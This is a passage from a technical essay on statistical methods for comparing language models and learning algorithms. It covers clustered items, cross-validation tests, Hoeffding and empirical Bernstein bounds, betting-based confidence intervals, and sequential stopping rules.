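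A small number of clusters also limits how small an exact test's p-value can be. *PORA* (2026), a method that decides when an AI agent should spend more effort on reasoning, scored 32.9 points higher than a comparison system on 155 memory tasks. The tasks fall into five groups, and tasks in the same group share a history. A sign-flip test on the five group averages has only 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, so its two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. The bootstrap interval over the same groups, 17.6 to 46.4 points, excludes zero, but Qiu's results are a reason to distrust such an interval when there are so few groups.

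### Repeated answers to one question

Ten answers to one question also form a cluster. Averaging them before the test leaves one observation per question. Miller warns against pooling them (entering each answer as a separate observation).

Suppose A and B each answer the 300 items ten times, and their paired differences have a variance of 0.1764, half of which is prediction noise. Averaging the ten differences for each item divides the noisy half by ten, which leaves a variance of 0.0882 + 0.0088 = 0.0970 per item and a standard error of 1.8 points. Pooling all 3,000 differences divides the whole 0.1764 by 3,000, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points. If the models were equally good, a test with the pooled standard error would give a significant result about 40% of the time at alpha 0.05. The design effect corrects this exactly. The ICC is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5,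 and multiplying the pooled variance by 5.5 brings the standard error back to 1.8 points.

With enough repeated answers, the choice of unit can reverse the verdict, as happened in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026). This study tested a method that picks ten varied answers from a pool of 100 and compared it with ten ordinary samples. On 50 questions from GSM8K, at least one of the ten answers was correct 91.5% of the time with the new method and 92.5% without it. Each question had 100 pools, so the data form a table of 50 questions by 100 pools, and the same sign-flip test can run along either side:

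- **Over questions:** average each question over its 100 pools, then test the 50 differences. The p-value is 0.12.
- **Over pools:** average each pool over the 50 questions, then test the 100 differences. The p-value is below 0.00001.

Both calculations are correct. The test over pools shows that the one-point loss would almost certainly appear again if the model answered the same 50 questions again. The test over questions shows that 50 other questions might not produce a loss. In Wang's terms, the test over pools accounts only for prediction noise, while the test over questions also accounts for data noise.

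The two p-values differed even more on a set of 100 ambiguous database queries. One version of the method recovered 0.5 points more of the valid interpretations than a simpler way of choosing varied answers, with p = 0.54 over questions and p < 0.00001 over pools. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* treats the test over questions as primary, which is right for any claim that the method works better in general.

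### Retrained classifiers

The tests so far treat A and B as finished models, but researchers who propose a training method usually want to claim that it tends to produce better models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells trains one classifier and sells it in the instrument, so only that classifier's accuracy matters. A junk-mail filter retrains itself on each user's messages, so its maker has to choose the better learning algorithm.

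A comparison of algorithms has to account for variation from the choice of training data and from randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's starting weights. McNemar's test on one pair of trained classifiers measures neither. To measure them, researchers train each algorithm several times, usually by cross-validation when data are scarce. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. This gives ten differences in performance between the two algorithms. A paired t-test would treat these differences as independent, even though the training sets overlap.

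The ten differences are not independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Repeated random splits are worse, since their test sets overlap too. Suppose there are K splits, and the differences from any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean difference is then 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be if the splits were independent. This is the design effect with all the splits in one cluster. The t-test also underestimates the variance of a single difference. It uses the spread between splits, which omits the variance that all splits share, so its estimate is on average 1 − ρ times the true value.

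A common approximation sets ρ to the share of the data used for testing. With 10 random splits and a fifth of the data in each test set, the t-test understates the variance by a factor of (1 + 9 × 0.2)/0.8 = 3.5. If the differences are normal, its false-positive rate at alpha 0.05 is then about 26%. With 20 splits it is about 40%, so adding splits makes the test less reliable.

Dietterich compared five tests in simulations and on real learning algorithms, and concluded that nobody should use the t-test over random train-test splits. The t-test over ten-fold cross-validation had a somewhat raised false-positive rate and the most power. McNemar's test and a new test, the 5×2 cross-validation t-test, had low false-positive rates.

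The new test splits the data in half at random five times. For each split, the researcher trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. If p_i1 and p_i2 are the two differences in error rate from split i, and p̄_i is their mean, the test computes

s_i² = (p_i1 − p̄_i)² + (p_i2 − p̄_i)²

t = p_11 / √[(s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + s_4² + s_5²)/5]

and compares t with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The two training sets within a split have no data in common, which removes the worst of the overlap. The drawback is that each algorithm trains on only half the data, so the test assumes that the better algorithm at that size is also better at full size.

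If an algorithm can practically be trained only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, the only one of the five with an acceptable false-positive rate in that case. Dietterich recommends the 5×2 test when ten training runs are practical, because it is slightly more powerful and directly measures variation from the training data.

The numerator of the 5×2 test uses only the first of the ten differences, so the order of the splits can change the verdict. Suppose the five splits give differences of 3 and 1, 4 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 5 and 1 points. If the 5 happens to come first, t is 2.80 and the result is significant (p = 0.04). If a 1 comes first, t is 0.56 (p = 0.60). Alpaydin's *Combined 5 × 2 cv F Test* (1999) removes this dependence by using all ten differences:

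F = Σ_i Σ_j p_ij² / (2 Σ_i s_i²)

The F distribution here has 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 86/32 = 2.7 regardless of order, which is below the 5% threshold of 4.74. In Alpaydin's simulations, this test produced fewer false positives and had more power than Dietterich's version.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) took a different route and corrected the ordinary t-test for the overlap:

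t = d̄ / [s_d × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)]

Here d̄ and s_d are the mean and standard deviation of the K differences. The uncorrected test has only 1/K under the root. The added term comes from setting ρ to the test share and does not shrink as K grows. With 20 splits and a fifth of the data used for testing, the mean difference must exceed 1.15 standard deviations to be significant, or 0.47 without the correction.

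Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, show how much this reduces power. They trained three image classifiers on sets of 30 to 800 tissue scans, with 50 repetitions at each size, and used a very large separate test set to establish which classifier was better. The corrected test was well calibrated. When they compared a classifier with itself, the test found a false difference in at most 8% of runs with two splits and at most 6% with three to ten. But it never found the difference with 20 splits in nine of the 14 comparisons where one existed, and its best detection rate was about a third.

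At the two largest sizes, the cross-validation average over 20 splits ranked the weakest network last in every repetition, but the test detected its deficits in only 10% to 32% of them. Eve and colleagues also found that repeated splits improve the estimate of a single algorithm's score more than the usual approximation implies. With a fifth of the data used for testing, the approximation limits the benefit to that of a test set five times larger. After 200 splits on simulated data, the measured benefit matched a test set about 5 times larger for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 15 times larger for a less stable one. The correction may therefore be stricter than necessary for unstable algorithms, although these gains account only for noise from small test sets, not variation between training runs.

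Training a model several times can also reveal failures that a single run misses. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits, but its training occasionally failed badly, so BERT had the higher average. Comparisons identified BERT as better in 24% of repetitions with one split and in 56% with 20 splits. A researcher who will train once and can discard a failed run may still reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

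### Matching the unit to the claim

| Claim | Independent unit | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| **These two models differ on questions like these** | The item, or the source if items share one | Paired t-test or McNemar, with clustered standard errors if needed |
| **This training method produces better models for this task** | A training run on fresh data | 5×2 F-test or corrected t-test when data are scarce |
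| **This method is better on new datasets** | The dataset | Wilcoxon or paired t-test on one difference per dataset |

Adding more questions to each benchmark does not make up for having few benchmarks. If A beats B on five benchmarks of 10,000 questions each, each of the five gaps may be clearly established. But the claim that A would also win on a sixth benchmark rests on only five observations, so the smallest p-value a sign test can give is 0.0625, as with the five groups of memory tasks. Dietterich objected that the sign and Wilcoxon tests ignore the uncertainty of each dataset's result. Ignoring it mostly reduces power, because noisy results make the gaps vary more across datasets, which makes significance harder to reach.

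The same distinction applies to prompt optimization. If A and B are the best prompts that two optimizers found, the 300 items can show that prompt A is better than prompt B. Another run of either optimizer would produce a different prompt, so a claim about the optimizers needs several runs of each. Few developers can afford to train a large language model more than once. A comparison of two such models is therefore evidence about those two models, but it provides only one observation about the methods that produced them, however many questions it uses.

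## Hoeffding's bound and what its caution costs

CAPO's second premise is that a paired t-test is less conservative than Hoeffding's bound, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (Krueger, Panknin and Braun, 2012) recounts how Maron and Moore applied the bound to model selection in the 1990s with Hoeffding races, which drop weak models during an evaluation.

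On the 300 items that A and B answered, Hoeffding's 95% interval is more than three times as wide as the t interval. Other methods offer the same kind of guarantee with much narrower intervals.

### The inequality and its proof

Suppose n independent scores all lie between a and b. Let X̄ be their average and μ its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality says that for any ε > 0,

P(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²)

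The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so doubling it covers both, as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*. Setting the doubled limit equal to alpha and solving for ε gives an interval:

X̄ ± (b − a)√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any λ > 0. The average exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when exp(λΣ(X_i − μ)) is at least exp(λnε).
2. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of reaching c times its expected value. The probability in question is therefore at most the expected value of the first exponential divided by exp(λnε). Because the scores are independent, that expected value is the product of n exponential moments, E[exp(λ(X_i − μ))].
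3. Hoeffding showed that each exponential moment is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).
4. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²(b − a)²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε/(b − a)² makes this as small as possible and gives the inequality.

Because of the third step, Hoeffding's bound treats all scores as if they had the largest possible variance. A normal variable with mean zero and variance v has an exponential moment of exp(λ²v/2), so the limit in that step is the exponential moment of a normal variable with variance (b − a)²/4. No distribution between a and b has a larger variance, and only an even split between the two extremes reaches it.

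### What the guarantee covers

Hoeffding's interval contains μ with probability at least 1 − α for any distribution within the range and any number of items. The t interval has this guarantee only for normal data.

The guarantee requires the analyst to know the range in advance, so the bound cannot be used for running times or costs with no upper limit. The analyst must also fix the number of items beforehand, because an interval for a fixed sample size can fail if the results determine when to stop, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) warn in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

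The observations must be independent, but they need not have the same distribution. If the 300 items came from 60 passages with five questions each, the analyst would have to use the 60 passage averages as the observations. The half-width for the gap between A and B would then be 35 points, even if the questions within a passage were only weakly related.

### The cost for models A and B

The paired differences lie between −1 and 1, so b − a is 2 and the half-width of the 95% interval is

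√(2 ln(40)/300) = 0.157

That is 15.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the t interval. Hoeffding's interval for the gap runs from −9.7 to 21.7 points, so A's lead is not significant. Raising alpha would not change this, because even as alpha approaches 1, the half-width falls only to 6.8 points, which is still more than the observed gap of 6.

If A and B were equally good and disagreed on 18% of items, a gap of 15.7 points would be 6.4 standard errors, so the test's real false-positive rate would be less than one in a billion, far below its stated 5%. This caution leaves the test with almost no power. If the true gap were 6 points, the test would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of detecting it with 300 items. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,620 items, compared with 385 for the t-test.

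For the interval to exclude zero when the observed gap is δ, the two methods need

n_Hoeffding = 2 ln(2/α)/δ²

n_t = z²σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the paired differences and z is 1.96 at alpha 0.05. With a gap of 6 points and a variance of 0.1764, Hoeffding's bound needs about 2,050 items and the t-test about 189. The gap cancels from the ratio:

n_Hoeffding/n_t = 2 ln(2/α)/(z²σ²) = 10.9

### Where the loss comes from

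The ratio is the product of two factors. The first, 1/σ² or 5.7, arises because Hoeffding's formula uses the range of the scores but not their variance. Differences between −1 and 1 can have a variance of 1 only if the models disagree on every item and each wins half, whereas A and B disagree on 18% of items.

The second factor, 2 ln(2/α)/z², is 1.9 at alpha 0.05. It falls to 1.5 at the Bonferroni threshold for six models, 0.0033, and rises to 2.8 at CAPO's alpha of 0.2, where the total ratio is about 16. This factor comes from Markov's inequality, which overstates how often a nearly normal average strays far from its mean. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that Hoeffding's bounds were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

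When a single model's accuracy is near 50%, the variance is close to the maximum for scores of 0 or 1, so only the second factor widens Hoeffding's interval, making it about 39% wider than the standard one. The bound is much looser for differences between similar models. For two versions of the long-video method that disagree on 2.5% of items, it would need about 77 times as many items as a t-test.

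Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper bound. It helps when the average is close to one end of the range, as with an accuracy of 98%. Differences between similar models average close to zero, in the middle of their range, where the sharper bound is practically the same as the familiar one.

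### Pairing does not narrow the bound

Pairing reduced the standard error of the gap from 3.8 to 2.4 points by removing the effect of shared difficulty. It doesn't similarly tighten Hoeffding's bound, which depends on the range of the differences, because shared difficulty affects only their variance.

A separate Hoeffding interval for each model's accuracy has a half-width of √(ln(40)/600), or 7.8 points. The accuracies must therefore differ by more than 15.7 points for the two intervals not to overlap, the same gap that a single interval on the paired differences requires. But two separate 95% intervals are guaranteed to both be correct only 90% of the time, and correcting for this raises the required gap to 17.1 points. The paired interval's only advantage is that it doesn't need this correction, since it is a single interval.

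Hoeffding's bound would give a narrower interval if the models answered separate sets of items. Hoeffding's paper includes a bound for the difference between two independent averages, which JanO quotes in a forum question, *Hoeffding inequality for the difference of two sample means?* With 300 items per model and none in common, its half-width is 11.1 points. The paired bound is wider because it has to allow for the possibility that A succeeds exactly where B fails, which independent samples rule out. A developer who insisted on Hoeffding's bound would therefore do better to give the models different questions, even though the same questions are better for a t-test.

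Averaging several answers to each question does not narrow Hoeffding's interval either. In the earlier example, averaging ten answers reduced the standard error to 1.8 points, but the averaged differences can still lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's half-width remains 15.7 points.

### Bounds that use the observed variance

If the variance V were known, Bennett's inequality would give a tighter limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average falls short of its expected value by no more than

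√(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + (b − a)ln(1/δ)/(3n)

where δ now stands for an error probability. For A and B, the two-sided half-width would be 7.4 points, about half of Hoeffding's. But the true variance is unknown, and substituting the sample variance would bring back the problem of batches that happen to contain few discordant items.

Maurer and Pontil (2009) solve this in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most (b − a)√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Inserting this upper limit into Bennett's inequality adds a term of 2(b − a)ln(1/δ)/(n − 1). Together with Bennett's own third, this makes the factor 7/3 in their result. Each of the two statements gets half the error probability, and a two-sided interval halves it again, which gives a half-width of

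√(2V ln(4/α)/n) + 7(b − a)ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1))

where V is now the sample variance. This is an empirical Bernstein bound. Wu and Seldin (2022) state it for a general range in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*.

For A and B, the first term is 7.2 points and the second is 6.8, for a total of 14.0. The second term shrinks with 1/n and eventually becomes negligible, but it is still 2.0 points at 1,000 items, about the number needed for the interval to exclude zero at a gap of 6 points. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the penalty for estimating the variance "relatively small". That is true for large samples, but with 300 items the penalty nearly doubles the half-width, from 7.4 to 14.0 points.

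In small samples, the bound is even wider than Hoeffding's. With the variance of A and B, it becomes narrower only at 196 items or more. In a batch of 30 items, the second term alone is 70 points, so the interval would be useless even if the models gave identical results.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) derived the exact variance condition under which empirical Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding's bound for scores between 0 and 1. Kotte also tested the bounds on language models that can decline to answer, looking for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would provably stay below a target. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence measure and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, empirical Bernstein 72, and a betting method 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound certified more than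 empirical Bernstein where the variance condition failed.

Wu and Seldin's split-kl bound is a better way to handle differences that can only be −1, 0 or 1. It separately limits the share of items that only A gets right and the share that only B gets right, using a bound designed for proportions, and then subtracts the second from the first. For A and B, the first share lies between 7.2% and 18.3% and the second between 2.8% and 10.9%, so the gap lies between −3.7 and 15.5 points. In Wu and Seldin's simulations with 100 items, empirical Bernstein was looser over most of the range than split-kl and the other two bounds they tested.

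### Betting on the difference

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive intervals from a betting game. To test whether the true gap is zero, they imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction κ of current wealth on A before each item. The result D_i multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + κD_i. If the true gap is zero, the game is fair whatever the distribution of the scores, so expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending with at least 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

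The bettor can test any other value m by using 1 + κ(D_i − m) instead. The 95% interval contains every m for which wealth stays below 20. Because either model could be better, the bettor splits the initial money equally between a bet on A and a bet on B, so a single bet has to multiply its share by 40 to reach 20 on its own.

For a fixed number of items, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a stake close to √(2 ln(2/α)/(nσ²)), with σ² estimated from earlier items. If the variance of 0.1764 were known in advance, the stake for A and B would be 0.37. Each of A's 36 wins would then multiply the wealth by 1.37, each of its 18 losses would multiply it by 0.63, and the 246 ties would leave it unchanged. Overall, the wealth would grow by a factor of 20, short of the required 40, and the interval would run from −0.6 to 12.9 points.

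Hoeffding's bound corresponds to the same game with worse odds. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are both special cases of the betting approach. In Hoeffding's version, each item multiplies the wealth by exp(κD_i − κ²/2), so every tie reduces it. With 246 ties, even the best stake chosen in hindsight turns one unit into 1.7.

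With a well-chosen stake, the betting interval needs about 360 items to exclude zero at a gap of 6 points. That is 1.9 times as many as the t-test needs, a factor that comes from using Markov's inequality. A bettor who doesn't know what to stake could spread the money evenly over all stakes from −1 to 1. Wealth would then reach only 3.4 units after 300 items, and the test would need about 500 items. Some of the extra items are needed to keep the test valid under repeated looks at the data.

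When stakes depend on earlier results, the order of the items affects the interval, so two analysts with the same data can get different intervals. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the wealth over many random orders, though in their experience this neither helps nor hurts. Kotte takes the smallest final wealth over 22 orders, which is more cautious. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) addresses the remaining loss by choosing stakes so that the interval approaches the usual normal one in large samples.

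### When caution is worth paying for

Hoeffding's bound can prevent a false positive that the t-test often gives for the two coding agents from the section on sample size. The agents have equal averages, but agent A leads by 0.02 on every task except the 2% where it fails. About 55% of 30-task samples contain no failure, and in those the t-test wrongly declares a difference. Hoeffding's 95% interval for the same samples runs from −48 to 52 points, which includes the true difference of zero. The interval is wide, but 30 tasks do provide little information about rare failures.

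A valid two-sided test at alpha 0.05 that allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction needs at least 183 tasks without a failure to declare A better. A run of n such tasks has probability 0.98^n, which stays above 2.5% until n reaches 183. A bettor who stakes everything on A needs 187 tasks, empirical Bernstein about 1,020, and Hoeffding's bound more than 18,000.

Hoeffding's bound also avoids a problem with CAPO's length penalty, which can make the t-test return a p-value of zero against the longer of two equally accurate prompts. On a batch of 30 items, Hoeffding's interval at alpha 0.2 extends 39 points on either side, so the longer prompt is not eliminated.

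*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reports simulated evaluations in which language models answered each problem many times. The quantities estimated included the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. A bootstrap interval contained the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 settings, while every method with a finite-sample guarantee covered it in every run. But the bootstrap treated the observed success rate on each problem as the true one, which introduces a bias that a comparison of average scores does not have. The study is therefore evidence against trusting approximations in general, but only weak evidence about the paired t-test on 300 right-or-wrong items.

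### The same guarantee for less

For right-or-wrong scores, long-established exact methods provide a guarantee while being less conservative than Hoeffding's bound. The Clopper–Pearson interval for a single accuracy uses the binomial distribution and contains the true value at least 95% of the time at any sample size. For A's score of 70%, it runs from 64.5% to 75.1%, compared with 62.2% to 77.8% for Hoeffding's interval. The exact McNemar test, which compares two models, is also valid at any sample size and gives p = 0.020 for A and B. At the same two-to-one ratio of wins to losses, the result would become significant at 28 wins and 14 losses, which would take about 230 items.

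Hoeffding's bound is loose because the only information it uses about the scores is their range. *STaR-Bets* (2025) explains that classic bounds of this kind give up tightness in small samples for a simple formula. The formula is useful in mathematical proofs and for planning, because it gives the width of the interval before anyone has collected data, but neither use is a reason to choose the bound for analysing results.

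Graded scores used to lack an exact method as simple as Clopper–Pearson, but an interval that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 now provides one. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that, by a result of Vlassis and Thomas, the interval's coverage holds at every sample size. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that Gaffke's interval has the same endpoints as Clopper–Pearson for right-or-wrong scores.

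To find the lower limit, the analyst adds one imaginary observation at the lowest possible score, gives all n + 1 values random weights that sum to 1, and computes the weighted average. The analyst repeats this many times, and the lower limit is the value that 2.5% of the averages fall below. The upper limit comes from the same procedure with the imaginary observation at the highest possible score. The method resembles Owen's repair of the bootstrap, which also uses random positive weights, but it adds the extra observation to allow for extreme results that the sample does not contain.

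For the paired differences of A and B, Gaffke's interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points, only slightly wider than the t interval. When every difference is −1, 0 or 1, it excludes zero exactly when the exact McNemar test is significant. This is because the fraction of the random weight on wins and losses that falls on A's wins has a beta distribution, whose tail equals the coin-toss probability in McNemar's test. On 30 tasks that coding agent A never failed, Gaffke's interval runs from −9.8 to 13.3 points. It includes zero, so it correctly does not favor either agent, and it is far narrower than Hoeffding's.

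| Method | 95% interval for A minus B, 300 items | Items needed at a 6-point gap | Guarantee for any scores in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired t-test** | 1.2 to 10.8 points | 189 | No |
| **Gaffke** | 0.9 to 11.1 points | about 230 | Yes |
| **Betting, well-chosen stake** | −0.6 to 12.9 points | about 360 | Yes |
| **Split-kl** | −3.7 to 15.5 points | about 780 | Yes |
| **Empirical Bernstein** | −8.0 to 20.0 points | about 1,000 | Yes |
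| **Hoeffding** | −9.7 to 21.7 points | about 2,050 | Yes |

Most of the extra items that Hoeffding's bound requires are therefore unnecessary for a guarantee. For A and B, the bound requires eleven times as many items as the t-test, but a guarantee is possible with about 20% more.

CAPO's second premise is correct, but it compares the t-test with the weakest method in the table. At CAPO's alpha of 0.2, Hoeffding's bound would eliminate few prompts. It would require a gap of 12.4 points after all 300 items, compared with 3.1 for the t-test. In the first batch of 30, a prompt would need at least 12 more wins than losses, but prompts that disagree as often as A and B would differ on only five or six items.

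The exact McNemar test comes closer to the t-test. In the first batch, it needs four losses and no wins to eliminate a prompt, while the t-test needs two losses and no wins, partly because its false-positive rate is higher than stated.

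## Stopping early without inflating false positives

The tests and bounds so far assume that someone fixes the number of items in advance and looks at the results once. But scores often arrive batch by batch, and a developer who sees A clearly ahead after 180 items may want to skip the other 120. Medical researchers also looked at results early. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, investigators had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who said whether they had a rule for stopping early, 22 had none.

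### How repeated looks cause false positives

Suppose A and B are equally good, and a developer runs a test at alpha 0.05 after every batch and stops at the first significant result. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The developer's tests share much of their data, so the actual rate is lower. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this rate in 1969. The table gives Pocock's figures for normal data and equally spaced tests, along with the stricter alpha each test needs to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

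| Looks | False-positive rate at alpha 0.05 per look | Alpha per look for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 0.05 |
| **2** | 8% | 0.0294 |
| **5** | 14% | 0.0158 |
| **10** | 19% | 0.0106 |
| **20** | 25% | 0.0075 |

The false-positive rate reaches 37% at 100 looks and 53% at 1,000, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. When two models are equal, the observed gap and its standard error shrink at the same rate as items accumulate, so their ratio keeps varying with the same spread. By the time the sample has grown tenfold, nine tenths of the data are new and the ratio is largely independent of its earlier value. With enough looks, the ratio will eventually exceed 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

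A fixed-sample Hoeffding bound fails for the same reason, but more slowly. For a single model with 50% accuracy, the 95% bound lies 2.7 standard errors from the average, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0066. This is just below the 0.0075 in the last row of the table, so the bound's real error rate stays under 5% for 20 looks, but not for an unlimited number. For the gap between A and B, the bound lies 6.4 standard errors from the average, and no realistic number of looks would raise its error rate above 5%.

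### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

The simplest fix is to divide alpha by the number of looks, so with an alpha of 0.05 and ten looks, each look uses 0.005. This works with any valid test or bound. For A and B, it increases the half-width of Hoeffding's bound at 300 items from 15.7 to 20.0 points. A developer who doesn't know how many looks there will be can use alpha/(k(k + 1)) at look k, because those shares never add up to more than alpha. The tenth look then uses 0.00045.

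Dividing alpha by the number of looks is too strict because it ignores the overlap between looks. With ten looks and an overall alpha of 0.05, each look can use a threshold of 0.0106, about twice the 0.005 that division allows. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with nearly the same figure, 0.0107, and with insisting that a trial's protocol state the number and timing of its looks.

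The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, the lead has to exceed 2.413 standard errors, and SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* gives the same figure. The SAS manual compares the matching p-value of 0.0158 with a single-look value of 0.025, but 0.0158 is two-sided and should be compared with 0.05. Pocock illustrated the boundary with a lymphoma trial that had five looks. At the last one, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other, with p = 0.04. This would have been significant in a single planned test, but with five looks the result was "interesting but inconclusive".

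Pocock saw no clear statistical advantage in making the early looks stricter than the later ones, but a year later O'Brien and Fleming published a boundary that does this. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, their rule stops when the standardized difference exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. For right-or-wrong items, the rule is practical because it requires the same lead in wins at every look. With five looks and about 54 discordant items expected in total, A has to be 15 wins ahead of B, whether after 60 items or 300.

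Suppose the 300 results for A and B had arrived in five batches of 60, as follows.

| Items | Discordant items won by A and by B | Lead in standard errors | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 8 and 3 | 1.51 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| **120** | 15 and 7 | 1.71 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| **180** | 22 and 10 | 2.12 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| **240** | 28 and 13 | 2.34 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
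| **300** | 36 and 18 | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

An uncorrected test would stop at 180 items, O'Brien–Fleming at 240 and Pocock at 300. With ten planned looks instead of five, the Pocock threshold would be 2.56, and A's lead would not be significant even at the end.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* advises treating early results cautiously because they are unstable. Early results that lead to a stop also exaggerate the gap between the models. If the first batch contains ten discordant items, A can cross the Pocock threshold only by winning at least nine of them, which means an observed gap of at least 13 points. If the true gap is 6 points, a developer who stops there and reports the observed gap will overstate it by at least a factor of two. O'Brien–Fleming makes such early stops very rare.

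Planned looks can reduce the average number of items needed to detect a real difference. Detecting a true 6-point gap between A and B with 90% power takes about 515 items in a single look. By Pocock's calculations, five looks raise the maximum by 21%, to about 620, but lower the average by 31%, to about 350. Most of the saving comes from the first extra look, since two looks already lower the average by 22%, and testing after every observation would save no more than five looks do. If the models are equal, however, nearly every evaluation with five looks uses the full 620 or so items, compared with 515 for a single look.

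*Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports that, with three looks, O'Brien–Fleming raises the maximum sample 1.6% above the single-look size, compared with 15% for Pocock. The difference comes from how each boundary divides the permitted error among the looks. Of a one-sided 2.5%, the Pocock version uses 1.10 percentage points at the first look, 0.79 at the second and 0.60 at the third, whereas the O'Brien–Fleming version uses 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78. Lan and DeMets generalized this approach. In their method, the analyst fixes an error-spending schedule in advance and computes each threshold from the share of the data that has arrived. The timing of the looks can then change, as long as the results don't influence it.

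Developers also stop comparisons that look unlikely to show a difference. In simulations of right-or-wrong outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that uncorrected stopping for futility lowers both the false-positive rate and the power, because some real differences don't show in the early data. Uncorrected stopping for an apparent difference raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks at the data and above 11% with four. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept the false-positive rate and power near their targets, and with two looks they raised the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519 observations per group.

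### A bet that can stop at any time

Group-sequential boundaries need a planned end, but a public leaderboard has none, and a developer may decide to buy another 200 items only after seeing the first 300. The betting game from the previous section also works without a planned end.

Suppose the bettor starts with one unit and always stakes a quarter of current wealth on A. Ties change nothing, and the first four discordant items go to A, A, B and A:

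- A wins, and wealth rises from 1 to 1.25.
- A wins again, and it rises to 1.56.
- B wins, and it falls to 1.17.
- A wins, and it rises to 1.46.

If the models are equally good, each discordant item is a fair coin toss. With current wealth w, the expected wealth after the next toss is ½(1.25w) + ½(0.75w) = w. Wealth therefore cannot grow on average, however long the game lasts.

This limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20. Suppose the bettor quits as soon as it does. Quitting early cannot make a fair game profitable, so average wealth is still at most 1. If a share p of all games reach 20, they contribute at least 20p to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because wealth is never negative. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. More generally, Ville's inequality says that under the null hypothesis, wealth ever reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha. Markov's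 inequality gives the same limit for only one chosen moment. Because Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, the developer can check the results after each item and stop for any reason, including what they show.

If the bettor instead spreads the initial unit evenly over all stakes from −1 to 1, where a negative stake backs B, total wealth after b wins for A and c for B is

2^(b+c) × b! × c!/(b + c + 1)!

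On the five batches above, the bettor's wealth would be 1.0, 1.1, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.4, so this test would not stop. Because it allows unlimited looks, it requires more wins than the other tests. Of the 54 discordant items at the end, A needs to win 35 for significance in a single test or at the last O'Brien–Fleming look, 36 at the last of five Pocock looks, and 39 to bring the bettor's wealth to 20.

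At each step, the values of the gap against which wealth has never reached 20 form an interval. These intervals make up a confidence sequence, which means that with 95% probability every one of them contains the true gap. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Stopping early can still exaggerate the observed gap, but the interval reported at that point keeps its guarantee.

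### The price on a real leaderboard

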